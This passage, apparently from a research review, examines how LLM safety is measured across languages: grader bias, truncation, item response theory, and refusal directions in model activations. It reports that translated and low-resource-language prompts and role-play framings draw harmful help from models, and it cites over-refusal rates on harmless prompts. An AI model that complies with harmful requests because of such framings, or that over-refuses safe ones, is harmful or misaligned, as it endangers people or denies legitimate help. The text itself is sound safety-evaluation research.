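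Refusals were even harder to count. The judge detected fewer than half of model 1's Japanese refusals. In Farsi, where a blunt refusal can seem impolite, models tended to explain first and decline later, and the judge usually missed refusals that did not come at the start. In Kiswahili, it counted more refusals than people did. Using this judge would make the refusal gap look too wide in Farsi and too narrow in Kiswahili.

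Refusal rates alone are also a poor measure of safety. On the same 400 prompts in Mandarin, one model refused 44% and the other refused 23%. In French, more than 80% of the responses that did not refuse were still acceptable, often because they offered general information or a legal alternative.

The judge could also react to details that should not matter. A request for a ballad about a gunslinger who keeps the peace with illegal ammunition produced an English story about a man named Caleb and a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name. The judge accepted the English story but rejected the Farsi one for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons.

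### What has to match before two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an unsafe rate as an estimate of a probability. They say that for this probability to be meaningful, a tester must first specify a standard for what counts as harmful, a population of requests, the conditions of the test (such as the model's settings and what an attacker may do), and a rule for combining attempts.

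Adding prompts to a benchmark does not make refusal rates comparable across languages if annotators apply different standards. If the English annotators accept only an outright refusal and the Telugu annotator also accepts an irrelevant answer, a thousand more prompts per hazard would narrow the margin of error around each rate, but the rates would still measure different things. A drug trial would have the same problem if it compared three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, however many patients took part.

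A precise standard can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define a harmful response as any that contains the word "hibiscus", which would be clear but useless. A rule that counts only responses opening with "I cannot" as refusals is less absurd, but in Farsi it would mostly measure how politely the model phrases its response, rather than whether it refuses.

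To show that the refusal gap between two languages differs between two types of harm, grading has to be comparable in four cells (two languages by two harms) instead of two. If a grader were stricter in one language by the same amount on every hazard, the bias would cancel out when the gaps are compared, as it does with uniform method bias in translation. It would not cancel out if the grader were stricter only about privacy, or if test conditions affected some hazards more than others, as a limit on response length does.

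### Safe because the model could not answer

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. They stopped each response after 768 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Scripts such as Bengali need more tokens for the same content, so the limit cut off more responses outside English. Cutting an answer short makes it look less specific and less convincing, which lowers its harm score, while a refusal usually comes in the first sentences, before the cutoff.

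The limit on answer length probably affects some hazards more than others, although the study doesn't test this. It can cut off the essential part of a long technical procedure, but it rarely affects an insult that fits in a sentence. A model could therefore appear to have a narrower gap between languages for weapons than for hate speech only because its weapons answers were cut off.

On 90 harmful prompts with adversarial framings, many of them long role plays, refusals rose sharply in some languages. In Bengali they rose from 28.9% to 56.7% for Llama and from 18.9% to 60.0% for Qwen, and in Hindi Qwen reached 58.9%. When the models did not refuse, their responses were also less harmful outside English. On a 100-point scale, Llama's scored 51, compared with 73 in English, and Qwen's scored 55, compared with 73. Al Sahili and colleagues suggest that the models are worse at following long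 role plays in these languages, and that truncation may explain part of the lower scores.

On direct requests Llama showed the opposite pattern, refusing 97.5% of one set of harmful prompts in English and 80.6% in Bengali. Its refusal rate was therefore 17 points lower in Bengali than in English on direct requests, but 28 points higher on role play. If a benchmark tested fraud only with direct requests, and weapons with an even mix of direct requests and role play, it would show Bengali as 17 points worse on fraud and about 5 points better on weapons, even if the model treated fraud and weapons the same.

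Gaikwad left out the copyright prompts, the most obvious case where a model may fail to comply because it can't. On the remaining prompts, the model gave 35 unsafe responses out of 375 in five other languages and none out of 75 in English. If the true rates were equal, the probability of a difference this large would be 0.0013 according to a significance test. The test treats the 375 responses as independent, although they come from the same 75 prompts, each given in five languages.

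The grading is a more serious concern because a small safety classifier supplied all the labels and nobody measured its errors. If it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless non-English responses, as XSafety's grader did in Hindi, it would label about 37 of 375 responses unsafe even if all were harmless. The two classifiers are different, so 10% is not an estimate of this one's error rate, but native speakers could settle the question by reading just 35 responses.

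Leaving out one category also doesn't guarantee that the model understood the rest. *Disentangling Language Effects* tested comprehension separately by asking models to state in English the goal of each harmful request. Four small open models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

The same models, working from a retrieved web page, gave harmful help in 64.3% of their English responses and 52.7% of those in the four other languages. The lower rate outside English seems to reflect a rise in unusable answers, from 8.2% to 22.0%, rather than safer behavior, since the estimated refusal rate stayed near 25%. With copyright requests excluded, the unsafe rate was similar across languages on requests the models understood (67.9% in English, 71.0% in the other languages) but fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in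 the other languages on requests they did not understand. An LLM sorted the refusals from the unusable answers without a human check, so both shares are approximate.

The unsafe rate rose from 46.5% to 60.7% in four commercial models, which understood far more of the requests. Weak language skills may therefore hide a safety gap that appears when models understand more, and this could change the ranking of hazards.

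### Harmless requests as a control

A model can refuse more harmful requests in one language because it recognizes harm better in that language or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Testing only harmful prompts can't show which, so Al Sahili and colleagues included XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that superficially resemble them. The refusal rates for Qwen2.5-7B follow.

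| | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 6.4% | 75.1 |
| Hindi | 83.9% | 19.8% | 64.1 |
| Turkish | 75.1% | 20.6% | 54.5 |
| Persian | 76.6% | 22.9% | 53.7 |

Counting only refusals of unsafe prompts makes Qwen look slightly safer in Hindi than in English. But its over-refusal rate tripled in Hindi, so it was more cautious in general and worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Llama, by contrast, refused fewer unsafe prompts in most other languages, down from 97.5% in English to 69.5% in Turkish.

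Harmless requests can also serve as a control, to check whether models are more willing to comply with any request in a given language. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, the four commercial models agreed to open a web page for a harmful purpose 39.1% of the time when the request was in English and 73.3% when it was in Igbo. They agreed to harmless requests close to 95% of the time in both languages, so they had not simply become more willing to open pages in Igbo, although a rate that high had little room to rise.

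Neither control is broken down by hazard, though general caution may well differ between hazards. A hypothetical model might, for example, refuse almost anything in Bengali that mentions medicines.

| Refusal rate | Harmful, English | Harmful, Bengali | Harmless, English | Harmless, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 90% | 90% | 5% | 45% |
| Fraud | 90% | 70% | 5% | 5% |

In Bengali, the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts falls by 40 points for drugs and by 20 for fraud, so the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones on drugs than on fraud. Testing only harmful prompts would make fraud seem to be the problem, because protection against drug requests would seem to have carried over perfectly. The model needs Bengali examples of ordinary questions about medicines, and more refusal training on drugs would make it worse. A single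 pool of harmless prompts on mixed subjects would miss this, because it would average the 45% refusal rate for harmless drug prompts with the 5% for harmless fraud prompts.

Harmless counterparts also have to remain harmless when translated. An LLM judge labeled each of Al Sahili and colleagues' prompts as harmful or harmless, seeing each one separately. The translation got the same label as the English original for 99.2% of one set of plainly harmful requests, but for only 90.2% of XSTest, whose prompts are borderline. Part of the difference is the judge's own error, since borderline prompts are hard to classify even in English.

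The control also doubles the number of refusal rates needed to compare two hazards in two languages, from four to eight. If the rates are about equally variable, keeping the same margin of error requires twice as many prompts for each rate, and so four times as many responses in total.

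## Separating the hazard, the language and the single prompt

A model's unsafe rate on weapons requests in Bengali depends on how cautious the model is, how hard the requests are to refuse, how Bengali affects its responses in general, and how Bengali affects its responses to these requests in particular. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University tried to estimate these influences separately by applying a method from educational testing to 1.9 million responses. Their audit of MultiJail's translations uses the prompt-specific gaps from this analysis.

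### Item response theory

Two pupils who each score 60% on different exams may not be equally able, because one exam may be harder. Item response theory deals with this by estimating every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together, from which pupils answered which questions correctly. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. A common extension multiplies that difference by the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones.

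In a safety test, the language model is the pupil and a safe response counts as correct. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines a difficult prompt as one that even fairly safe models tend to answer unsafely. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies item response theory to eight benchmarks and 192 models and finds that about ten well-chosen prompts are enough to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks.

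In this framework, differential item functioning means that a prompt's difficulty depends on the language. It is probably common, judging by other translated tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 open models on translated maths and general knowledge questions. It found that 48.3% of the maths questions tested and 31.8% of the knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for how hard each language was overall. Science questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions on business, the humanities and other subjects.

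### The equation

Zhang and colleagues sent MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the cheaper and faster versions. They ran most models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten responses to each prompt in each language. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 (full help) to 5 (clear refusal), and scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe. The team treated invalid responses as missing, and invalid and missing responses together made up only 0.7% of the data.

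For prompt i, configuration j and language L, the model is

log-odds of a safe response = α[i] × ((θ[j] + δ[j,L]) − (β[i] + γ[L] + τ[i,L]))

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safe the configuration is overall |
| δ (delta) | How much safer the configuration is in this language than in English |
| β (beta) | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder the language makes every prompt |
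| τ (tau) | How much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
| α (alpha) | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero, so the other languages are measured against it. As an invented example, let α be 1, θ be 2 and β be −1. The log-odds in English are then 3, which is a safe rate of 95%. If Bengali makes every prompt harder by 0.5, the rate falls to 92%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Bengali, the rate falls to 73%.

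The equation has no term for the hazard category. If the language gap in Bengali were unusually wide for weapons, the weapons prompts would tend to have positive values of τ in Bengali, so Zhang and colleagues look for such hazards by averaging τ over the prompts with a given tag. The equation also assumes that each configuration has one safety score for all hazards.

A value of τ is hard to interpret without the prompt's discrimination, because the equation multiplies the two. Discrimination averaged 2.72 and ranged from 0.27 to 8.11. The prompt about starting a car to steal it has a τ of 8.2 in Bengali. At average discrimination, that would change the log-odds by about 22, so a model that failed half the time in Bengali would fail about once in five billion attempts in English. At the lowest discrimination, it would change them by 2.2, and the same model would fail about one time in ten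 in English. Either the car prompt discriminates poorly, or models handled it so safely in English that the size of the gap is hard to estimate from the data. Either way, ranking prompts by τ makes this one look more extreme than ranking them by unsafe rates would.

### Anchors and the sparsity prior

Suppose every prompt is harder in Thai than in English by the same amount. In the equation, this could appear as one language effect, with a positive γ, or as 315 separate prompt effects, each with the same positive τ. Both fit the data equally well, so the analysis needs a further assumption.

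Test designers usually fix the scale with anchors, which are questions they have reason to think work the same way in every group. A conventional search for prompts that behaved alike in all ten languages found none. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the 40 prompts whose behaviour differed least from English on average, leaving out those that were almost always safe or almost always unsafe. They required τ to stay very close to zero for these prompts.

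For the remaining 275 prompts, the analysis added a sparsity prior called a horseshoe prior. A prior is an assumption about which values are plausible, and the fitting procedure weighs it against the data. The horseshoe prior assumes that most prompt-specific gaps are near zero and a few are large, so it pulls small estimates toward zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

The prior therefore favours a few prompts with wide gaps over a slight weakness spread across a whole hazard. This probably matters only for small gaps, since each prompt has about 610 responses in each language (61 configurations, ten responses each). But the prior could hide a modest shift across all the fraud prompts.

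Choosing anchors before there is a common scale is somewhat circular, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the method on simulated data with known gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, evenly split between harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When all the gaps went in the same direction, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random, because the shifted prompts then look like the language's normal behaviour and the unshifted ones look like exceptions. When the mix of gaps resembled the estimates from the real data, 27% of the anchors were wrong, but those estimates came from the same anchors, so this result only checks consistency.

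Bad anchors distort comparisons between hazards within a language less than they distort comparisons between languages. They mostly shift every τ in a language by a similar amount, and that shift cancels out when comparing Bengali weapons prompts with Bengali fraud prompts.

The equation also assumes that a prompt has the same discrimination in every language, but there is evidence against this. Dhar and colleagues fitted each language separately and measured how well the languages agreed on the order of the maths questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a separate test found signs of unequal discrimination for non-anchor prompts in an average of 5.6 of the nine other languages. If a prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones sharply in English but poorly in Swahili, the equation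 can represent that only by adjusting other terms, and τ may absorb some of the difference.

### When English is the least safe language

In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that English was the safest of the ten languages for both ChatGPT and GPT-4. On the same prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that English was the least safe language for 22 of their 61 configurations: all 16 xAI Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations, and two of the five Claude configurations.

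Different settings of one model give similar answers, so the 61 configurations are not independent cases. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. If language made no difference, English would be least safe for about one or two. When all configurations were pooled, English also had the highest unsafe rate, but Grok heavily influenced that result because it supplied a quarter of the configurations and had the highest unsafe rates.

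Grok could look safer in Bengali simply because it didn't understand the requests. To check, Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model to label Grok's responses in four languages as normal or as showing a failure to understand. They then recalculated the unsafe rates without the failures and the responses the provider had blocked.

| Language | Unsafe rate, all 16 Grok configurations | After the correction |
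|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction barely changes the gap. It would miss responses that showed an understanding of the request but were too vague to do harm, because the labelling rules counted any engagement with the subject as normal. But the team also read 300 prompts and responses from the configurations that were least safe in English, and reported detailed help in English but short refusals in low-resource languages, so the difference seems to be real for Grok.

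The same can't be assumed of weaker models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four small open models had to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. An audit of their harmless responses classed 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as language failures, such as incoherent text or a complaint about the language.

Translation may also explain the reversal on MultiJail, because its prompts were originally in English and may lose some of their force in other languages. Zhang and colleagues reply that the reversal also appears on XSafety, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. They describe XSafety's prompts as originally English too, but most were written in Chinese. This strengthens their reply, because most of the English versions are themselves translations.

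However, the two groups of 22 differ, with eight GPT configurations replacing eight Grok configurations on XSafety. Whether English comes last therefore depends partly on the prompts, even for a single model.

Other tests have found the same reversal. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), English was one of the least safe of ten languages for Claude Sonnet but the safest for open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives Llama-70B an unsafe rate of 11.9% in English and 6.8% in Bengali, while another open model, Olmo-32B, had 4.1% and 15.6% on the same prompts. A translation that had simply weakened the Bengali requests should have lowered the rate for both models. *AIR-BENCH Live* has DeepSeek R1 slightly safer outside English. (Its perfect scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no evidence either way, because the providers' filters blocked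 every prompt before it reached the model.)

The widest reversal is between English and Chinese. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested two DeepSeek models on a bilingual test set based on a Chinese safety standard. The table gives the unsafe rates and the gap between them, calculated as English minus Chinese.

| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | Gap | R1, Chinese | R1, English | Gap |
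|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | 4.5% | 9.9% | 5.4 | 14.8% | 59.5% | 44.7 |
| Discriminatory content | 14.1% | 21.1% | 7.0 | 27.3% | 54.3% | 27.0 |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | −1.2 | 28.0% | 69.0% | 41.0 |
| Rights infringement | 6.1% | 9.4% | 3.3 | 19.7% | 66.1% | 46.4 |

Ying and colleagues write that English was less safe in every category, but V3's rate for commercial misconduct is slightly lower in English. Their average gap of 21.7 points also combines very different averages for the two models, 3.6 points for V3 and 39.8 for R1.

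For R1, the size of the gap clearly depends on the hazard. The gap for discrimination is 19 points narrower than the one for rights infringement, and the standard error of that difference is about 3 points if each of the test's subcategories has 100 independent prompts. The discrimination gap is also the narrowest of the four in log-odds. But for V3, which is from the same developer and was tested on the same prompts, discrimination has the widest gap.

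The threshold for calling a response unsafe can also change which language has the higher unsafe rate. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tested 18 models. When partial help counted as unsafe, the models gave unsafe responses to formal Bengali prompts 63.3% of the time, about 13 points more than for English. When only full operational help counted, the rate was 13.5% for formal Bengali and 18.7% for English. The threshold probably matters less in Zhang and colleagues' data, where most responses scored either 1 or 5.

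### Theft without the car prompt

Zhang and colleagues ranked harm tags using the 100 highest values of τ. Theft came first, with an average of 4.02. Weapons, fraud, property crime and substance abuse each averaged 2.7 or slightly more, and discrimination averaged 2.17. Zhang and colleagues conclude that wide gaps cluster more in concrete, physical harms than in abstract ones, and cite earlier research in which models matched physical concepts across languages less well than abstract ones.

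A single request, the car prompt, accounts for theft's position. The paper reports this prompt's gap in eight languages, and all eight gaps are large enough to be in the top 100.

| Language | Gap (τ) |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 8.56 |
| Bengali | 8.20 |
| Thai | 7.92 |
| Javanese | 7.46 |
| Korean | 6.50 |
| Vietnamese | 5.45 |
| Italian | 5.03 |
| Chinese | 2.41 |
| Total | 51.53 |

The following calculation uses the paper's published figures but does not appear in the paper. Theft has 18 entries averaging 4.02, a total of about 72.4. Removing the car prompt's entries, which total 51.5, leaves ten entries that total 20.8 and average 2.08, below the average for discrimination. The paper does not give the car prompt's Arabic gap, but it must be below 3.11, the lowest value in the paper's list of the widest gaps. If that gap is one of the ten remaining entries, the other nine average between 2.0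 and 2.1, so the result hardly changes.

Native speakers confirmed that the Bengali translation of this prompt was wrong and that the Chinese one was weaker than the original. No one has shown that the other translations were faulty, and the Thai rater scored that version as at least adequate. Because τ measures the distance from English, the wide gaps may instead come from the English prompt. If an English slang word makes the crime unusually obvious, models will refuse the English prompt unusually often, and the prompt will show a wide gap in every other language.

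Theft is not the only tag that depends on one prompt. The next table removes the published entries for each tag's widest prompt and recalculates the average. (None of the published entries is tagged as discrimination, so that tag keeps its full average.)

| Harm tag | Entries | Average gap | Prompt removed | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 18 | 4.02 | Car theft, eight languages | 2.08 |
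| Child abuse | 2 | 3.90 | Selling drugs to children, Bengali | 2.61 |
| Fraud | 10 | 2.78 | Share dealing, Javanese | 2.45 |
| Property crime | 3 | 2.74 | Arson, Javanese | 2.14 |
| Substance abuse | 6 | 2.70 | Selling drugs to children, Bengali | 2.20 |
| Weapons | 16 | 2.70 | A biological agent, Swahili | 2.55 |
| Hate speech | 14 | 2.29 | Race in American cities, Italian and Chinese | 2.08 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 2.17 | None | 2.17 |

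The difference between the highest and lowest averages shrinks from 1.9 to 0.5. The weapons average stays near the top, and falls only to 2.42 if its second-widest entry, the Chinese one about household poisons, is also removed. There is still some support for a wider gap on weapons, but very little for one on theft in general. A developer who responded to the original ranking by adding hundreds of Swahili training examples about burglary and shoplifting would probably be fixing the wrong problem.

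Even the corrected averages describe only extreme cases. About 41% of prompt-specific gaps are negative, which means models handled the prompt more safely in that language than the other terms predict. Some of these are very large, since the 100 widest gaps in either direction average 3.7 and the 100 widest positive ones only about 2.7. A hazard could have several prompts among the widest positive gaps, as many among the widest negative ones, and no unusual gap overall. Averaging τ over all the weapons prompts, including the negative values, would better test whether weapons has a wider gap.

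Grading is also less reliable for the widest gaps. When GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini graded the same responses from three configurations, they disagreed on safe or unsafe for 17.7% of responses to the pairs with the 100 widest gaps, compared with 9.8% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that grading is not the main cause of τ, because the correlation over all prompts is only about 0.1. That conclusion is reasonable for the test as a whole, but the ranking of hazards uses only the widest gaps, where the graders disagree most.

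### What the 8.2% measures

Zhang and colleagues also regressed each prompt's τ on its language and harm category, which together explained 8.2% of the variation. The paper attributes the other 91.8% to individual prompts. Its description of the regression doesn't mention the product of language and category as a predictor, so the 8.2% may leave out some interactions between them.

Since τ is already a gap with English, the category term captures one kind of interaction between language and hazard. If weapons prompts were harder than expected in all nine other languages, the category term would capture that. If they were harder only in Bengali, it would capture just a small part of the effect, because it averages over the nine languages. Only a language-by-category term could capture the rest. Patterns like those Deng and colleagues reported for weapons in Bengali and substance abuse in Thai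 therefore fall mostly in the 91.8% that the paper counts as prompt-specific.

With nine languages and 18 tags, adding the product of language and tag requires 136 extra terms (8 × 17). Fitted to the 2,475 gaps from non-anchor prompts, that many terms would explain about 5.5% of the variation by chance. A rise in explained variation from 8.2% to 14% would therefore be weak evidence that hazards have different gaps in different languages, while a rise to 30% would be strong evidence.

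Chance may account for some of the 8.2% as well. Even if language and category had no effect, they would explain about 1% of the variation if each prompt's nine gaps were unrelated. If the nine gaps were identical, category alone would explain about 6%, because there would be only 275 separate observations. The share due to chance must lie between these figures, since each prompt's gaps are partly shared across languages. When Zhang and colleagues looked for common patterns in τ, two components explained 53% of the variation, and the first affected all nine languages about equally. That component describes prompts that, like the car prompt, behave differently in English than in the other languages.

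Random variation in the responses accounts for little of the remainder. Estimates of τ from two halves of the data correlated at 0.904, so this noise makes up roughly a tenth of the variation. The gaps are also shared across developers. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the equation gave a randomly chosen safe response a higher predicted safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. For models from a developer left out of the fitting, including τ raised this figure from 0.807 to 0.834. So a prompt that is unusually hard in Swahili for four companies' models tends to be hard for the fifth company's too. The cause is therefore more likely to be in the prompts, the grading or the training text the companies share than in any one company's safety training.

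Most of the variation in τ is between individual prompts rather than between hazards. The average gap may still differ slightly between hazards, even though prompts within each hazard differ much more. But a hazard's average, when based on a few prompts, mostly reflects which prompts happened to be in the test.

### Other reference languages and XSafety

To support their ranking, Zhang and colleagues refitted the equation nine times, each time measuring gaps from a different language instead of English. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The ranking of harm tags, averaged over the refits, correlated at 0.86 with the original. Child abuse, theft, fraud, substance abuse and weapons stayed near the top, and discrimination came eleventh.

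The results for individual prompts were less stable. On average, the lists of the 100 widest gaps measured from two different reference languages shared about 55 entries. That is far more than chance would produce, but nearly half of each list depends on the choice of reference language.

The refits could also show how much theft's ranking depends on the car prompt. Models had the most trouble with this prompt in Swahili, so it should have no wide positive gaps when Swahili is the reference language. It should still have wide gaps in most languages when the reference is Chinese, where its gap was much smaller. If theft ranked high in both refits, other theft prompts would have to be contributing. But the paper reports only the ranking averaged over all the reference languages, and theft could lead that average because the car prompt raised it in just some of the refits. Theft also came first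 when the team used one configuration per model, but that analysis used the same prompts, so it did not remove the car prompt's influence.

The second result comes from XSafety. Zhang and colleagues ran 308 of its prompts in each of ten languages on 53 configurations, and present the outcome as support for the clustering in physical harms. But the categories with the highest average τ were unsafe instruction topics and goal hijacking, which are forms of attack, not types of harm. *All Languages Matter* illustrates unsafe instruction topics with a request for a joke about feminism, which does not involve physical harm.

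The MultiJail hazard ranking did not carry over to XSafety. XSafety has no separate category for theft or weapons, so it could not have reproduced the ranking exactly. Its physical harm category, which mostly concerns injury and health, was not one of the top two. The XSafety results did again show that English is sometimes the least safe language and that the link between translation quality and τ is very weak.

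The XSafety run was also noisier, because each configuration gave only one response to each prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of models that differ in a single underlying trait, the main component captured 73% of the variation with ten responses per prompt but only 24% with one. Each XSafety category had about 22 prompts in this run, so one or two unusual prompts could have put either attack category at the top, as the car prompt did for theft.

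## Whether models refuse all hazards by one mechanism

If a model uses one mechanism for all refusals, a language it handles badly should weaken its protection against every hazard about equally. A much wider gap between languages for weapons than for fraud would then be a reason to suspect the prompts or the grading. But if the model has learned to refuse each hazard separately, its training to refuse weapons requests might fail to carry over to Bengali even if its training to refuse fraud requests carried over well. Researchers have looked for evidence in the responses of many models and in the internal activity of a few.

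### What the factor analysis found

Before fitting their item-response model, Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the responses of their 61 configurations. This method measures how strongly configurations' results on one prompt correlate with their results on another, then looks for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could produce those correlations. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation it accounts for. If models differed only in general caution, the first eigenvalue would be large and the rest close to zero. Separate traits for weapons, fraud and self-harm would give several eigenvalues of similar size.

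On MultiJail, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 that Zhang and colleagues required to treat safety as a single trait. They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. On XSafety the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. It may be lower because the XSafety run was noisier, which hides a shared factor, rather than because the hazards are more separate. XSafety also includes forms of attack, and a model that is good at refusing harmful requests could still follow a planted instruction.

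A dominant factor means that models that are safer on one hazard tend to be safer on others, but they need not refuse every hazard by the same mechanism. Unsafe rates ranged from 5.3% to 28.1% for xAI's Grok configurations, while no Claude or DeepSeek configuration exceeded 4.4%. A company that put less effort into every kind of safety training would produce models whose failures were correlated across hazards, even if those models refused each hazard by a separate mechanism.

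A dominant factor also doesn't rule out a language-by-hazard interaction, as these invented unsafe rates show.

| | Fraud, English | Weapons, English | Fraud, Bengali | Weapons, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 2% | 7% | 22% |
| Model 2 | 6% | 6% | 11% | 26% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

The rates rise by the same steps in every column, so all the correlations are 1. The first eigenvalue is 4 and the others are 0, which makes the data perfectly one-dimensional. Yet Bengali adds 20 points on weapons and only 5 on fraud. Correlations don't depend on averages, so a factor analysis that compares models with one another can't detect an interaction that all the models share. This matters for MultiJail, where the prompt-specific gaps were partly shared between companies.

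Zhang and colleagues also ranked the 18 hazards by difficulty for each configuration. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when they show no overall agreement, was 0.46, so the average rank correlation between two configurations was also about 0.46. Different models probably agree less than that, because the average includes several settings of the same model. Most configurations found requests for personal information the easiest hazard to handle safely, but the middle half of the rankings for fraud spanned ten places.

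Models have their own weak spots, although these may be specific to single prompts more than to whole hazards. After Zhang and colleagues removed what one general trait predicts, the remaining correlation averaged 0.027 between prompts on the same hazard and 0.004 between prompts on different hazards. Both averages are below 0.2, the level under which test theorists usually ignore such correlations.

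### A refusal signal shared between languages

Zhang and colleagues tested only closed models, whose internal activity outsiders can't inspect. With open models, researchers can record activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction, and each prompt can be scored by its position along that direction. Researchers call it a refusal direction if moving activations along it changes how often the model refuses.

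Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for refusal directions in 14 languages. The directions were roughly parallel, and the English one affected refusals in every language. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects. The exception was Yoruba, where strengthening the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%.

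If the direction is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less often in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models recognize harmful prompts less reliably outside English, where harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

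But the score predicts refusals poorly. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful prompts forming a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless prompts.

### Whether the model misses the harm or fails to act on it

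*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* disputes the explanation that models refuse less in some languages because they fail to recognize harm there. It covers three open models and 23 languages. The models refused about half as many harmful requests in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The team took a direction from ten high-resource languages and calculated how often, in each language, a harmful prompt scored higher on it than a harmless one. Most results were above 85%, compared with 50% by chance, including some in languages where the model seldom refused.

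Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. Strengthening the signal restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger boost.

Even if models refuse all hazards by one mechanism, a uniform drop in scores can make the percentage-point gap between languages vary by hazard, just as a uniform rise in log-odds can. Hazards that score far above the refusal threshold in English would lose few refusals, while those just above it would lose many.

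Some failures had other causes. The team boosted the signal for prompts that a classifier marked as harmful. The classifier had missed 94% of the prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse. For Qwen 2.5, 68% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had caught but the boost didn't fix. The study also counts only refusals, so some of the drop in low-resource languages may come from invalid responses, as in Somali.

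Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the distance between the average harmful and average harmless prompts along the English refusal direction, as a percentage of the same distance in English. For literal translations in Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, the distance was below 9% of the English one in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama. Using localized prompts instead changed little.

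These results are partly compatible because one study measured whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones, while the other measured how far apart the scores are. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 points higher than harmless ones on average in English but only 1 point higher in Hausa, where each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in Hausa is 10% of the difference in English, but a harmful prompt still outscores a harmless one about 92% of the time.

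That can't explain all of the disagreement, since six of the 12 percentages were negative, meaning the average harmful prompt scored below the average harmless one. These six include Amharic in Llama and Swahili in Qwen 2.5. But *Low-Resource Safety Failures* found that harmful prompts scored higher far more often than chance in both languages and in versions of both models.

One possible reason is that the studies looked at different layers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that the Bashkir and English directions in a larger Qwen 2.5 model were almost at right angles in the layer normally used but matched better in later layers. Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from layer 16, while *Low-Resource Safety Failures* used layer 10 for Llama and layer 15 for Qwen 2.5. The difference in layers is therefore a less convincing explanation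 for Qwen 2.5.

Ivanova also found that languages vary in how well they connect to the English signal. Strengthening that signal cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. These figures come from one model and machine translations, which Ivanova checked using her knowledge of related languages.

The choice of harmless prompts may also matter. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions on other subjects, so its scores could partly reflect subject or style. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used a stricter comparison. It paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt of the same structure and length, then trained a simple classifier on the activations in each of 18 languages.

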